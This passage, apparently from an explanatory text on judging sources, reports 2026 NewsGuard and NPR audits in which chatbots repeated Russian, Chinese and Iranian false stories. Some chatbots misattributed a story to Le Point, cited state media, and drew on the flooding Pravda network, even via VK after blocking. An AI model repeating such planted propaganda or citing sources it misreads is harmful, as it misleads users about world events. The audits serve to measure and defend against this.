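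A source's record can still help when a reader has nothing better to go on. In the calculation above, the agency's record made its answer much more likely to be right. Relying on a record makes sense if it concerns the same kind of question, the source has no strong reason to mislead, and the text really came from that source. A government's birth registry is reliable on dates of birth, but that does not make the government reliable on its own conduct in a war. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda*.

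The software that retrieves a page can protect its source label better than the model can. If the software records the address it downloaded the page from, the page's author cannot change that record by writing "according to *Nature*" in the text. The record does not prove that the page is right, or that the publisher using a convincing address is who it claims to be.

### Audits of deployed chatbots

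Chatbots with web search have to find sources as well as weigh them, and some false claims come from governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by people aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

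On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. A response counted as a success only if it opened by accurately answering or challenging the question, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes responses that were partly right. When someone asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI warned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

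NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search results, this time counting a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this measure, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some responses marked as failures gave useful context and links.

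State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed responses than in its successful ones. The sites may not have caused the failures, because stories with little independent coverage would lead to both more state-aligned sources and more errors. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second response is usually better. Xu and colleagues' results with reconsidered answers are consistent with this advice.

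A separate NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. With neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English responses and 33% of Mandarin ones. Mistral's chatbot responded in English that it found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net to support the same claim. The site is one of 13 fake news sites that a French government agency has linked to employees of Chinese state media.

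Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. This is plausible, though the chatbots' training and safeguards may also differ between languages. Results for individual chatbots are less certain because each answered only 20 of these questions per language. Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin amounts to three more wrong responses. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that in a later NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time.

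These audits do not clearly show whether chatbots are improving. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Over the same year, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search. Failure rates in the 2026 audits ranged from about a quarter to the Chinese chatbots' 53%, but the claims, questions and chatbots were different. NewsGuard's database of false claims is proprietary, although its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* offers researchers examples on request. The audits also use claims that are already circulating as falsehoods, so their failure rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

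One source of those claims is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, also called Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, which is far more repetition than a second copy of a table. Blocking the sites by address is only a partial defence. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting them directly in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, as sources.
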